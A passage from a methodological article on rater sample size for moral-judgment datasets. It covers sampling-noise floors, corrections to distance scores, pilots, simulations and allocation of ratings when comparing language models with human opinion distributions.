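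Sampling noise raises the scores of good models most. On an evenly divided item with 32 raters and 32 model answers, a perfect model scores 0.10 on average, a model off by 10 points scores 0.13, and one off by 20 points scores 0.21. When the real error is large, sampling errors in the two directions nearly cancel. Small samples therefore hide the differences between good models, and subtracting a perfect model's average score from a bad model's score makes the bad model look better than it is.

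Some benchmarks convert the distance into a score out of 100. *SimBench* gives 100 for a perfect match and 0 for a prediction no closer to the human shares than an even split. In 2025, the best of the 45 models it tested scored 40.8. On items that divide people 60/20/20, a model that predicted the population's shares exactly would score about 66 against a sample of 32 raters and about 91 against 500. *SimBench* therefore uses datasets with many participants.

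### How much of the moral gap is noise?

The Moral Dilemma Dataset of Russo and colleagues has 51,776 human judgments of 1,618 dilemmas, about 32 per dilemma, and the same number of answers from each model. The GPT models' gap from the human judgments was 0.25 overall and 0.34 on the most contested dilemmas. A panel of different models did slightly better, with gaps of 0.22 overall and about 0.30 on the most contested dilemmas.

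The noise floor is about 0.10 on an evenly divided dilemma and 0.08 on average over the dataset, which has roughly equal numbers of dilemmas at each level of consensus. On average, noise adds between zero and the floor to an absolute distance. The GPT models' real gap was therefore between 0.17 and 0.25 overall, and between 0.24 and 0.34 on the most contested dilemmas. Noise explains little of the increase on contested dilemmas, since the measured gap grew by 0.09 and the floor by only 0.02.

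Other features of the data may have widened the gap. People judged the original posts, but the models judged retellings by GPT-4o-mini, which removed the forum's language and structure. The researchers also kept only two of the forum's five verdicts, dropping "everyone is wrong", "nobody is wrong" and "not enough information". They report that the two they kept made up 98.6% of all verdicts, but also report their individual shares as 63% and 27%, which add up to 90%. In an earlier collection from the same forum, the other three verdicts made up about 16%.

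The voters were Reddit users who chose which posts to comment on and could read earlier comments. If they influenced each other, 32 votes contain less information than 32 independent ones, and the floor is higher than calculated here.

Russo and colleagues also tried to steer the models by adding to the prompt moral values drawn from the reasons people had given. The gap fell from 22 points to 8 overall, which is about what a perfect model would score, so further improvement would hardly show in this dataset. On the most contested dilemmas, it fell from 31 points to 5, half of what a perfect model would score. This may be partly because the researchers grouped the dilemmas by the same votes they scored the models against. The observed approval share in the most contested group is always between 40% and 60%, so a method whose answers always split evenly would be off by only about 5 points,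 whatever the population thinks.

### Scores of newer models

Those scores come from older models such as GPT-4o-mini, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they don't show how well current models perform. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) compared models with real subgroups in a large American opinion survey and found that GPT-5.5's error was 34 to 38% lower than GPT-4o-mini's on the same questions. If the gap on moral dilemmas shrank as much, it would fall from 0.25 to about 0.16, and a floor of 0.08 would matter far more.

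Newer models still miss much of the variation in moral and social judgments. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, how people in 90 societies would rate 150 everyday scenarios. The models estimated differences between societies at 43 to 49% of their measured size. Correcting for sampling noise in the survey raised this only to 47 to 54%, because the survey had more than 25,000 participants.

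Scores based on majority labels also need a human reference. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* reports that models matched the human majority in 88 to 89% of cases and that agreement among human raters was 88%. If the 88% is the agreement between pairs of raters, the two figures aren't directly comparable, because matching a majority is easier than matching another person. A typical rater would then match the majority in 88 to 94% of cases, so the models would have done about as well as one rater or somewhat worse.

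### Estimating the best attainable score

The problem is harder in SCRUPLES, where the median story has only eight judgments and some stories have thousands more than others. Lourie and colleagues therefore estimated the score of an *oracle*, an ideal model that predicts from the true share of the population that would give each judgment on every story, but without information about which people answered.

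Their method fits a Dirichlet distribution to the counts for all stories, as in the earlier section on shrinkage. For each story, it works out which population shares are plausible given the counts, calculates the oracle's score for each possibility, and averages these scores, weighted by probability. The result estimates the best attainable score for the whole dataset.

The main measure was *cross-entropy*, the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to each answer people chose. Lower is better. On the test stories, giving all five verdicts equal probability scores 1.609, the best model scored 1.030, and the estimated best attainable score was 0.742. The model therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between equal probabilities and the best attainable score. If the target were zero, it would have closed only about a third of the gap.

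Cross-entropy has an advantage over total variation distance when there are few raters. It is an average over people's answers, so a small sample doesn't raise a model's score on average. Even an oracle, which predicts the population's distribution exactly, scores above zero because people disagree. The oracle's score is hard to estimate, though, because the entropy of a small sample is usually lower than the population's.

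In simulations with three raters per story, the estimate of the oracle's score, which is the best possible score, was off by 1.1% for cross-entropy and accuracy, and by 3.1% for F1, a measure that balances missed answers against false ones. An error of 1.1% is about 0.008 in cross-entropy, much smaller than the model's distance of 0.288 from the oracle. Three raters can therefore be enough to estimate the oracle's score over thousands of stories. Lourie and colleagues tested the effect of choosing the wrong distribution separately from the effect of having few raters, so their combined effect remains unknown.

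### Ten raters and a neutral answer

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* compares 25 models with people on 2,262 requests for advice. In one, someone has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Ten raters chose between two actions for each request, and the researchers sampled each model's advice 20 times.

With ten raters, the 95% margin on an evenly divided scenario is 1.96 × √(0.25/10), or about 31 points, so an observed 50/50 split is compatible with anything from broad rejection to broad support. In the trip-booking scenario, all ten raters preferred to wait, while Grok 4 advised booking at once. By the exact interval described earlier, their unanimity is good evidence that at least 69% of such raters would wait.

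The study reports that where people were evenly divided, many models were off by nearly 50 points, because they recommended the same action almost every time. The gap shrank as human agreement grew. This pattern is probably real, but sorting scenarios by only ten votes each exaggerates it. Suppose every scenario divided people 70/30 and a model always recommended the more popular action. Its true gap would be 30 points everywhere, but the measured gap would be 50 points where the raters happened to split five to five, and 10 where nine of ten chose the popular action. Using half the raters to sort the scenarios and the other half to score the model would avoid this.

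The researchers also checked how often models sided with the majority when at least eight of ten raters agreed. Some of the strongest models failed to do so in 15 to 20% of these cases. Sampling error explains little of this. If every possible split of opinion in the population were equally likely before sampling, the majority in an eight-to-two sample would differ from the population's majority only about 3% of the time.

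Raters could also answer that neither action was preferable. The study counts each such answer as half a vote for each action, so a scenario with five votes for each action and a scenario with ten neutral votes both become 50%. Its measure of agreement then treats people as completely divided on the second scenario, although all ten gave the same answer. If 40% of people choose each action and 20% are neutral, while a model puts 50% on each action and none on neutral, the total variation distance is 0.20, but the measured gap is zero.

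Neutral answers made up only 7% of votes, and leaving them out did not change the main conclusions. Still, 7% of 23,000 votes is about 1,600, enough to make up half the votes on about 320 scenarios. The researchers published the individual answers, so others can check whether the neutral ones are concentrated in certain scenarios.

### Subtracting the noise

The simplest exact correction applies to *squared distance*, the sum of the squared differences between the model's shares and the raters' shares. Sampling K raters adds D/K to it on average, where D is the population's pairwise disagreement. A researcher can estimate D without bias from the same answers and subtract:

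corrected squared distance = measured squared distance − D/K

If the model's shares come from M sampled answers, she also subtracts the model's own pairwise disagreement divided by M.

In the mother's case, the raters' split of 60/20/20 gives a corrected disagreement of 0.70. For a model that predicts 80/10/10, the squared distance is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06, and the expected noise is 0.70/5 = 0.14. Subtracting the noise gives a corrected distance of −0.08. The estimate can be negative, even though a real distance can't, because it comes out too low for some items and too high for others. These errors cancel out in the average over many items. Setting the negative values to zero would bring the bias back.

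The same formula converts a model's error into a number of raters. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that on language inference, the pooled answers of 32 models estimated the share of people giving each answer about as well as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen people would. Their human shares came from about a hundred raters per item, and subtracting the sampling noise in those shares would raise 3.75 only to 3.9. With ten raters per item and no correction, the same panel would seem equivalent to about 2.8 people, and even a perfect panel would seem equivalent to only ten.

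Total variation distance has no such exact correction. For simulated Republican atheists, a small group in the survey, Rennard and Xypolopoulos split a measured error of 0.277 into 0.178 of real error and 0.099 of noise. But as they note elsewhere, noise doesn't subtract linearly from total variation, so 0.178 is a lower limit on the real error. Subtracting squares instead would give about 0.26. Their conclusion that rare groups are no harder to simulate doesn't depend on this subtraction, because it also held among groups of at least 100 people, where noise matters less.

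### Comparing people with people

Researchers can also measure the floor by randomly splitting the human raters in half and calculating the distance between the halves. In Rennard and Xypolopoulos's survey data, the halves were 0.079 apart for groups defined by one trait, such as age, and 0.147 apart for groups defined by three. The models' errors were about 1.8 to 4 times as large as these distances.

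Each half contains only half of the raters, so the distance between the halves overstates the floor for the full sample. With 32 raters on an evenly divided item, two halves of 16 differ by 0.14 on average, but a perfect model that outputs its shares directly would differ from the full sample by only 0.07 on average. Dividing the distance between halves by two corrects for this. If the researchers sample the model as many times as there are raters, they should divide by √2 instead.

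Comparing two separate human samples avoids the problem if they are the right size. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) draws a human comparison sample the same size as its test sample. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) estimates that a perfect model would score about 0.83 on its scale, but such a model could probably score higher, because the paper compares the models' 100 simulated respondents with only 53 real ones.

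A model's distance from human labels is easier to interpret when we also know how far human labels are from each other. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compares labels for speeches about migrants. A group of models was 0.49 from the human shares, only slightly more than the 0.45 between two sets of human labels. With broader categories, the models were 0.32 from the human shares and people were 0.19 from each other, which made the models' errors clearer.

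The best remedy is to use a larger human sample where one exists. *When Synthetic Users Fail* ran its models on about a hundred respondents per question but calculated the human shares from the full surveys.

### Putting an interval around the score

A corrected score still varies with the items and people in the sample. For a single item, *Wrong Together* (2026) adds the squared standard errors of the human and model shares. With 32 human raters and 32 model answers on an evenly divided dilemma, the two shares must differ by about 25 points for the difference to be significant. Asking the model a thousand times lowers this threshold to about 18 points, and only more raters can lower it much further.

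Researchers can use a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in an average over many items. If different people judged each item, resampling items is enough, because each item's result already includes its raters' sampling error. If the same people judged many items, researchers should also resample raters, keeping each rater's judgments together, because of the rater effects described earlier. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), which surveyed 132 people on 20 scenarios, supplements a bootstrap with a model that allows for differences between participants and between scenarios.

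Redrawing raters adds a second round of sampling error, so the redrawn distances are too large on average. It is safer to use only their standard deviation and place the interval around the corrected score.

The bootstrap should resample related items together. Eriksson and colleagues used 150 scenarios that combine 15 behaviors, such as kissing or reading a newspaper, with ten situations. To test whether models were more accurate about behaviors that people consider vulgar, they resampled whole behaviors. The correlation for GPT-5.4 was 0.51, but with only 15 behaviors, the interval ran from 0.08 to 0.65.

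## Setting the number for a new dataset

Study designers can rarely recruit more raters after a study ends, because the money is spent and the available workers have changed. They therefore need to set the number beforehand, by making three decisions on paper, running a pilot and running a simulation.

### Decide what error would matter

The designer first chooses the target population, which determines where to recruit and which groups need enough raters of their own. The designer then chooses what to estimate, such as the share of people who give each judgment on each dilemma, a ranking of dilemmas or an average over all of them. The last step is to set the largest tolerable error, which should be based on a decision that depends on the data. For example, if a developer wants a chatbot to present both sides whenever at least 30% of people dissent, an error of five percentage points could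 change how the chatbot handles a dilemma on which 28% dissent, but not one on which 5% do.

The next table gives a starting value of K for each purpose. The calculated figures come from the formulas in earlier sections, and the others come from Kohli's experiments on sentence inference and chatbot safety data.

| Purpose | Raters per item | Basis | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hear a 10% view at least once | 29 | Calculated | 95% chance of success |
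| All three shares within 20 points | 32 | Calculated | Three equal shares (the worst case), 95% of samples |
| All three shares within 10 points | 128 | Calculated | Same |
| All three shares within 5 points | 510 | Calculated | Same |
| Find the plurality answer when it leads by 10 points | About 214 | Calculated | A 45/35/20 split, 95% chance; a 55/45/0 split takes about 270 |
| Rank items by disagreement | 20 to 50 | Experiments, non-moral data | A model learns the ranking from about 2,000 items |
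| Compare two groups that differ by 20 points | About 100 in each group | Calculated | 60% against 40%, one answer to one item, 80% power |
| Train a model on pooled distributions | About 10 | Experiments, non-moral data | Thousands of items, with errors that average out |

A dataset with several purposes needs enough raters for the most demanding one. All the calculated figures assume independent raters drawn at random from the target population, so most projects should recruit more. If uneven weights reduce 100 raters to an effective 69, as in the earlier example, a project that needs 128 effective raters must collect usable ratings from 186 people. If 15% of recruits fail the quality checks, it has to start with about 219.

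### Run a pilot

The earlier advice was to use at least 60 raters and 30 items to split the variance in ratings. A pilot in which 60 people judge the same 30 dilemmas requires 1,800 ratings. The designer should draw the dilemmas at random from the full collection, because hand-picked ones would misrepresent how much dilemmas differ. If one in ten dilemmas in the collection is contested, a random sample of 30 will include at least one of them 96% of the time.

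The pilot shows whether people understand the wording, how many drop out and how often they answer "unsure". It also gives the rater variance, which determines how many different people the whole dataset needs, and shows how much the items vary, which determines how many dilemmas are needed to estimate an average.

*PainterBench* (2026), a test of AI models that make drawings, used a pilot to set K. Its designers wanted the average rating of each drawing to have a reliability of at least 0.75. If r is the reliability of a single rating, this takes 3(1 − r)/r raters, rounded up. A pilot with 30 drawings gave estimates of r for creativity and recognizability. Pessimistic bounds on these estimates called for 12 and 8 raters, and the designers used 12 for both questions. They had also set a cap of 25 in case the pilot went badly. Planning from pessimistic bounds makes sense for moral datasets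 too, but the target should be the error in the shares, since reliability describes averages.

Another approach is to resample the pilot's ratings at different values of K until a statistic stops varying. Inel and colleagues did this with Krippendorff's alpha and looked for the smallest number of raters at which its standard deviation was no more than about 0.01. That number ranged from 6 for judging which concepts are relevant to a video to about 90 for sorting product reviews. The number of items explains this range better than the difficulty of the tasks, which Inel and colleagues gave as part of the reason for the larger numbers. The task that needed 6 raters had 969 items, those that needed 11 or 12 had 208 to 234, and the one that needed 14 had 59. The product review task had only 20 items, as did a task on tweets about disasters, which needed 85 to 95 raters even though people agreed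 fairly well. Alpha averages over items, so it takes more raters to stabilize when there are few items, and the result can't be used to set K for estimating a single item's shares.

### Simulate the planned analysis, then fix K

The table's formulas cover one item or one comparison at a time. A real analysis usually combines many items, judged by overlapping sets of people, and a simulation can test all of it at once:

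1. Fit a model to the pilot that includes differences between items and between raters.
2. Use it to generate an artificial population whose true shares are known.
3. Draw raters from that population and assign items to them exactly as planned, for several values of N and K.
4. Run the whole analysis on the simulated answers, including the exclusion of careless raters, and record the error.
5. Repeat this a thousand times and choose the cheapest design that keeps the error tolerable in, say, 95% of runs.

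A researcher who plans to test for a difference should also simulate a population with no difference, to see how often the analysis produces a false positive.

Pandita and colleagues' method resamples whole raters, along with all their answers, and needs no fitted model. It works best with a large earlier dataset, since a small pilot contains only the opinions of the few people who happened to take part.

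The researcher should write down K, the exclusion rules and the analysis before the main collection begins. When no real difference exists, someone who checks the results after every batch and keeps recruiting until a difference becomes significant will find one far more than 5% of the time.

### Spending 20,000 ratings on 500 dilemmas

The simplest plan is to have 40 people rate every dilemma. For the same money, a two-stage plan is to collect 10 ratings on each dilemma (5,000 in all), then 100 more on each of the 150 that look most contested (15,000).

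To compare the plans, suppose the true split of opinion is 60/20/20 on 150 of the dilemmas and 80/10/10 on the other 350. The researcher picks the dilemmas with the highest measured pairwise disagreement.

| | 40 raters on every dilemma | Two stages: the 150 chosen | Two stages: the other 350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin on all three shares, worst case | 18 points | 11 points | 36 points |
| Average error in the shares of a 60/20/20 dilemma | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
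| Chance of hearing a 10% view | 99% | Over 99.9% | 65% |
| Number of the 150 divided dilemmas that land in the top 150 | About 132 | About 97 | – |

Using forty raters for every dilemma suits a dataset whose users may look up any of them. The two-stage plan is better for a project that needs detail on some contested dilemmas and can accept rough figures for the rest.

Its weakness is that ten answers don't reliably show which dilemmas are contested. About 53 of the 150 chosen would be false alarms, dilemmas with an 80/10/10 split whose first ten raters happened to disagree. It would also miss about 53 divided dilemmas because their first ten raters happened to agree.

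The extra ratings identify the false alarms. The chosen dilemmas have an average pairwise disagreement of 0.63 in the first ten answers and 0.48, the correct value, in the hundred new ones. But the missed dilemmas get no new answers, so they still look settled. Averaging the new figures for the chosen dilemmas with the old figures for the rest puts the dataset's average disagreement at 0.36, below the true value of 0.41.

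Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that when a procedure collects more data on whichever option has the higher average so far, the final averages tend to be too low. A high early average tends to fall as new data arrive, while a low one stays low because the procedure stops collecting data on that option. Suppose two options each succeed half the time, and a researcher tries both once, then tries the better one again. On average, both final success rates will be about six percentage points too low.

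ChaosNLI is an example of a two-stage design, because Nie and colleagues chose sentence pairs on which five earlier raters had split three to two. In a pilot, they also collected 50 labels on each of 100 pairs on which all five original raters had agreed. The average entropy was 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the chosen pairs from the same source, so some disagreement appeared even where the first five raters had been unanimous.

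### Repairing the two-stage plan

The researcher can fix this by building that kind of check into the design. Each of the 100 dilemmas that look most contested gets 100 extra ratings, and so does each of 50 drawn at random from the other 400. The total is still 15,000 extra ratings, but they no longer all go to the dilemmas that look most contested. Each of the 400 has a one-in-eight chance of selection, so each of the 50 chosen gets a weight of 8 to represent eight dilemmas. The top 100 were certain to be chosen, so each gets a weight of 1.

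If 10 of the 50 random dilemmas are divided, about 80 of the 400 probably are. The 95% interval is wide, roughly 40 to 120, but the researcher could not make this estimate without the random draw. The researcher can also use the weighted set to score AI models, because it represents all 500 dilemmas and has accurate shares for each one it contains. To estimate only the average disagreement, the researcher can use the first ten answers on all 500 dilemmas, with the usual correction for small samples. The researcher collected these 5,000 answers before selecting any dilemmas, and they give a standard error below 0.01.

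*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to data that an AI model has labelled. Few cases are flagged, so checking a sample of them quickly shows how many are false alarms. The misses are scattered among a much larger number of unflagged cases, so a researcher has to check some of those as well. In the paper's application, removing the misses eliminated the bias, while removing the false alarms did not reduce it.

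### Adaptive allocation

A researcher can also decide after each batch which dilemmas the next raters should judge. In theory, the best allocation is much more even than the two-stage plan. Shekhar, Javidi and Ghavamzadeh (2019), in *Adaptive Sampling for Estimating Multiple Probability Distributions*, studied how to divide a fixed number of samples so that the worst-estimated distribution is as accurate as possible. For squared distance, each dilemma's share of the raters should be proportional to the sum of p(1 − p) over its answers, which is its pairwise disagreement. In the example, this gives about 55 raters to each divided dilemma and 33 to each of the others. The average error would be 0.07 for both kinds. With 40 raters for every dilemma, it would be 0.08 for the divided ones and 0.06 for the others. Even a researcher who knew the true disagreement in advance would therefore gain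 little over equal allocation, so giving 110 raters to some dilemmas and 10 to others makes sense only if the divided ones matter much more.

Since each item's disagreement isn't known in advance, Shekhar and colleagues' algorithm estimates it from the answers so far and adds a margin for uncertainty. The margin is large for items with few answers, so the algorithm doesn't neglect an item just because its first few raters happened to agree.

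Predicting disagreement before collecting any answers is harder. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* suggests giving controversial texts more raters, but its models' predictions correlated with observed disagreement at only about 0.3 to 0.45. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* tested a model that predicts how much each further rating would help. On two datasets of emotions in conversation, the model did better than spreading ratings evenly at all five budgets tested. It did worse on another dataset, where the available features gave almost no information about individual items. Simpler rules, such as adding raters where the prediction was least certain, gave no consistent benefit. These panels had only three raters per item, so the results may not apply to panels of 40.

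Raters can also be allocated by group. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) combined a language model's ratings with a small number of human ones. The researchers used an initial random batch to learn which kinds of people the model predicted badly, then collected more ratings from those people. Every possible rating had some chance of being selected, and they weighted each answer by the inverse of that chance. On politeness, people aged 50 and over supplied 12.2 ratings on average instead of 9.2, and the error in that group's average fell from 13.6 to 11.2 percentage points. However, the average error across all three age groups rose from 6.4 to 7.1 points, and on offensiveness it rose from 3.9 to 6.0. The method is worth considering when the priority is a group the model predicts badly, but not for reducing the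 average error across groups.

Some adaptive methods would damage a moral dataset by removing disagreement. In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) predict which workers will disagree with the majority and cancel their assignments. On images of street scenes, this removed 35% of repeated ratings and kept more than 99.9% of the majority labels. The method is useful for deciding whether a picture shows a pedestrian, but in the case of the mother who reads her son's messages, it would remove the dissenting answers that the dataset is meant to record.

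### What to publish

Inel and colleagues list several templates for documenting a dataset, including datasheets and data statements. They also cite a review of 150 papers on classifying tweets, many of which said little or nothing about the raters. For a dataset of moral judgments, other researchers need at least the following:

- **Individual answers.** Include the answers of excluded raters, marked with the reason for exclusion, so that others can apply different rules.
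- **Rater identifiers.** Publish each rater's random code with the answers, and give traits only in broad bands, because a full set of someone's moral views together with an exact age and town could reveal who they are.
- **Assignment.** State who saw which items, in what order, and how the items were allocated. For a two-stage design, add the stage of each answer and each item's chance of selection.
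- **Wording.** Give the full text of the items, instructions and answer options, in every language used.
- **Recruitment.** Report the target population, the source of the raters, dates, pay, quotas, entry tests and the number who dropped out.
- **Intervals.** Give them for item shares as well as for overall results, and name the method.

### Signs that K was too small

The published shares can suggest that a dataset had too few raters. If most intervals include both a clear majority and a minority, the dataset can't support claims about single items. If average disagreement rises noticeably after the small-sample correction, K was probably too small to rely on the uncorrected scores. Another warning sign is that the groups of items change when different raters judge them (see the section on clustering).

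A more general check is to split each item's raters randomly into two halves, calculate the same score from each half, and correlate the two sets of scores across items. In the worked example, splitting 40 raters into two groups of 20 would give disagreement scores that correlate at only about 0.42, which implies a reliability of about 0.6 for all 40. With ten raters split into two groups of five, the correlation would be about 0.14. So 40 raters are enough to separate most divided dilemmas from the others, but not to rank the dilemmas precisely.

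Low reliability also limits how well any model can appear to perform. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) used split halves to measure the reliability of ratings of how safe streets look in photographs. A model that predicted the population's average perfectly could reach a correlation of only 0.37 with a single rating per photograph, 0.78 with the average of ten and 0.87 with the average of twenty. The typical photograph had five ratings, for which the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.67.

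Agreement between raters can be low even when K is large enough. Inel and colleagues compared repeated rounds of the video task, each with 15 raters. Agreement within each round was low, with an alpha between 0.25 and 0.44, but the share of raters who called each concept relevant correlated at 0.85 or more between rounds, so the raters disagreed in much the same way each time. If a second round of the same size, with the same wording and recruitment, gives a clearly different ranking of items, the first round probably had too few raters.
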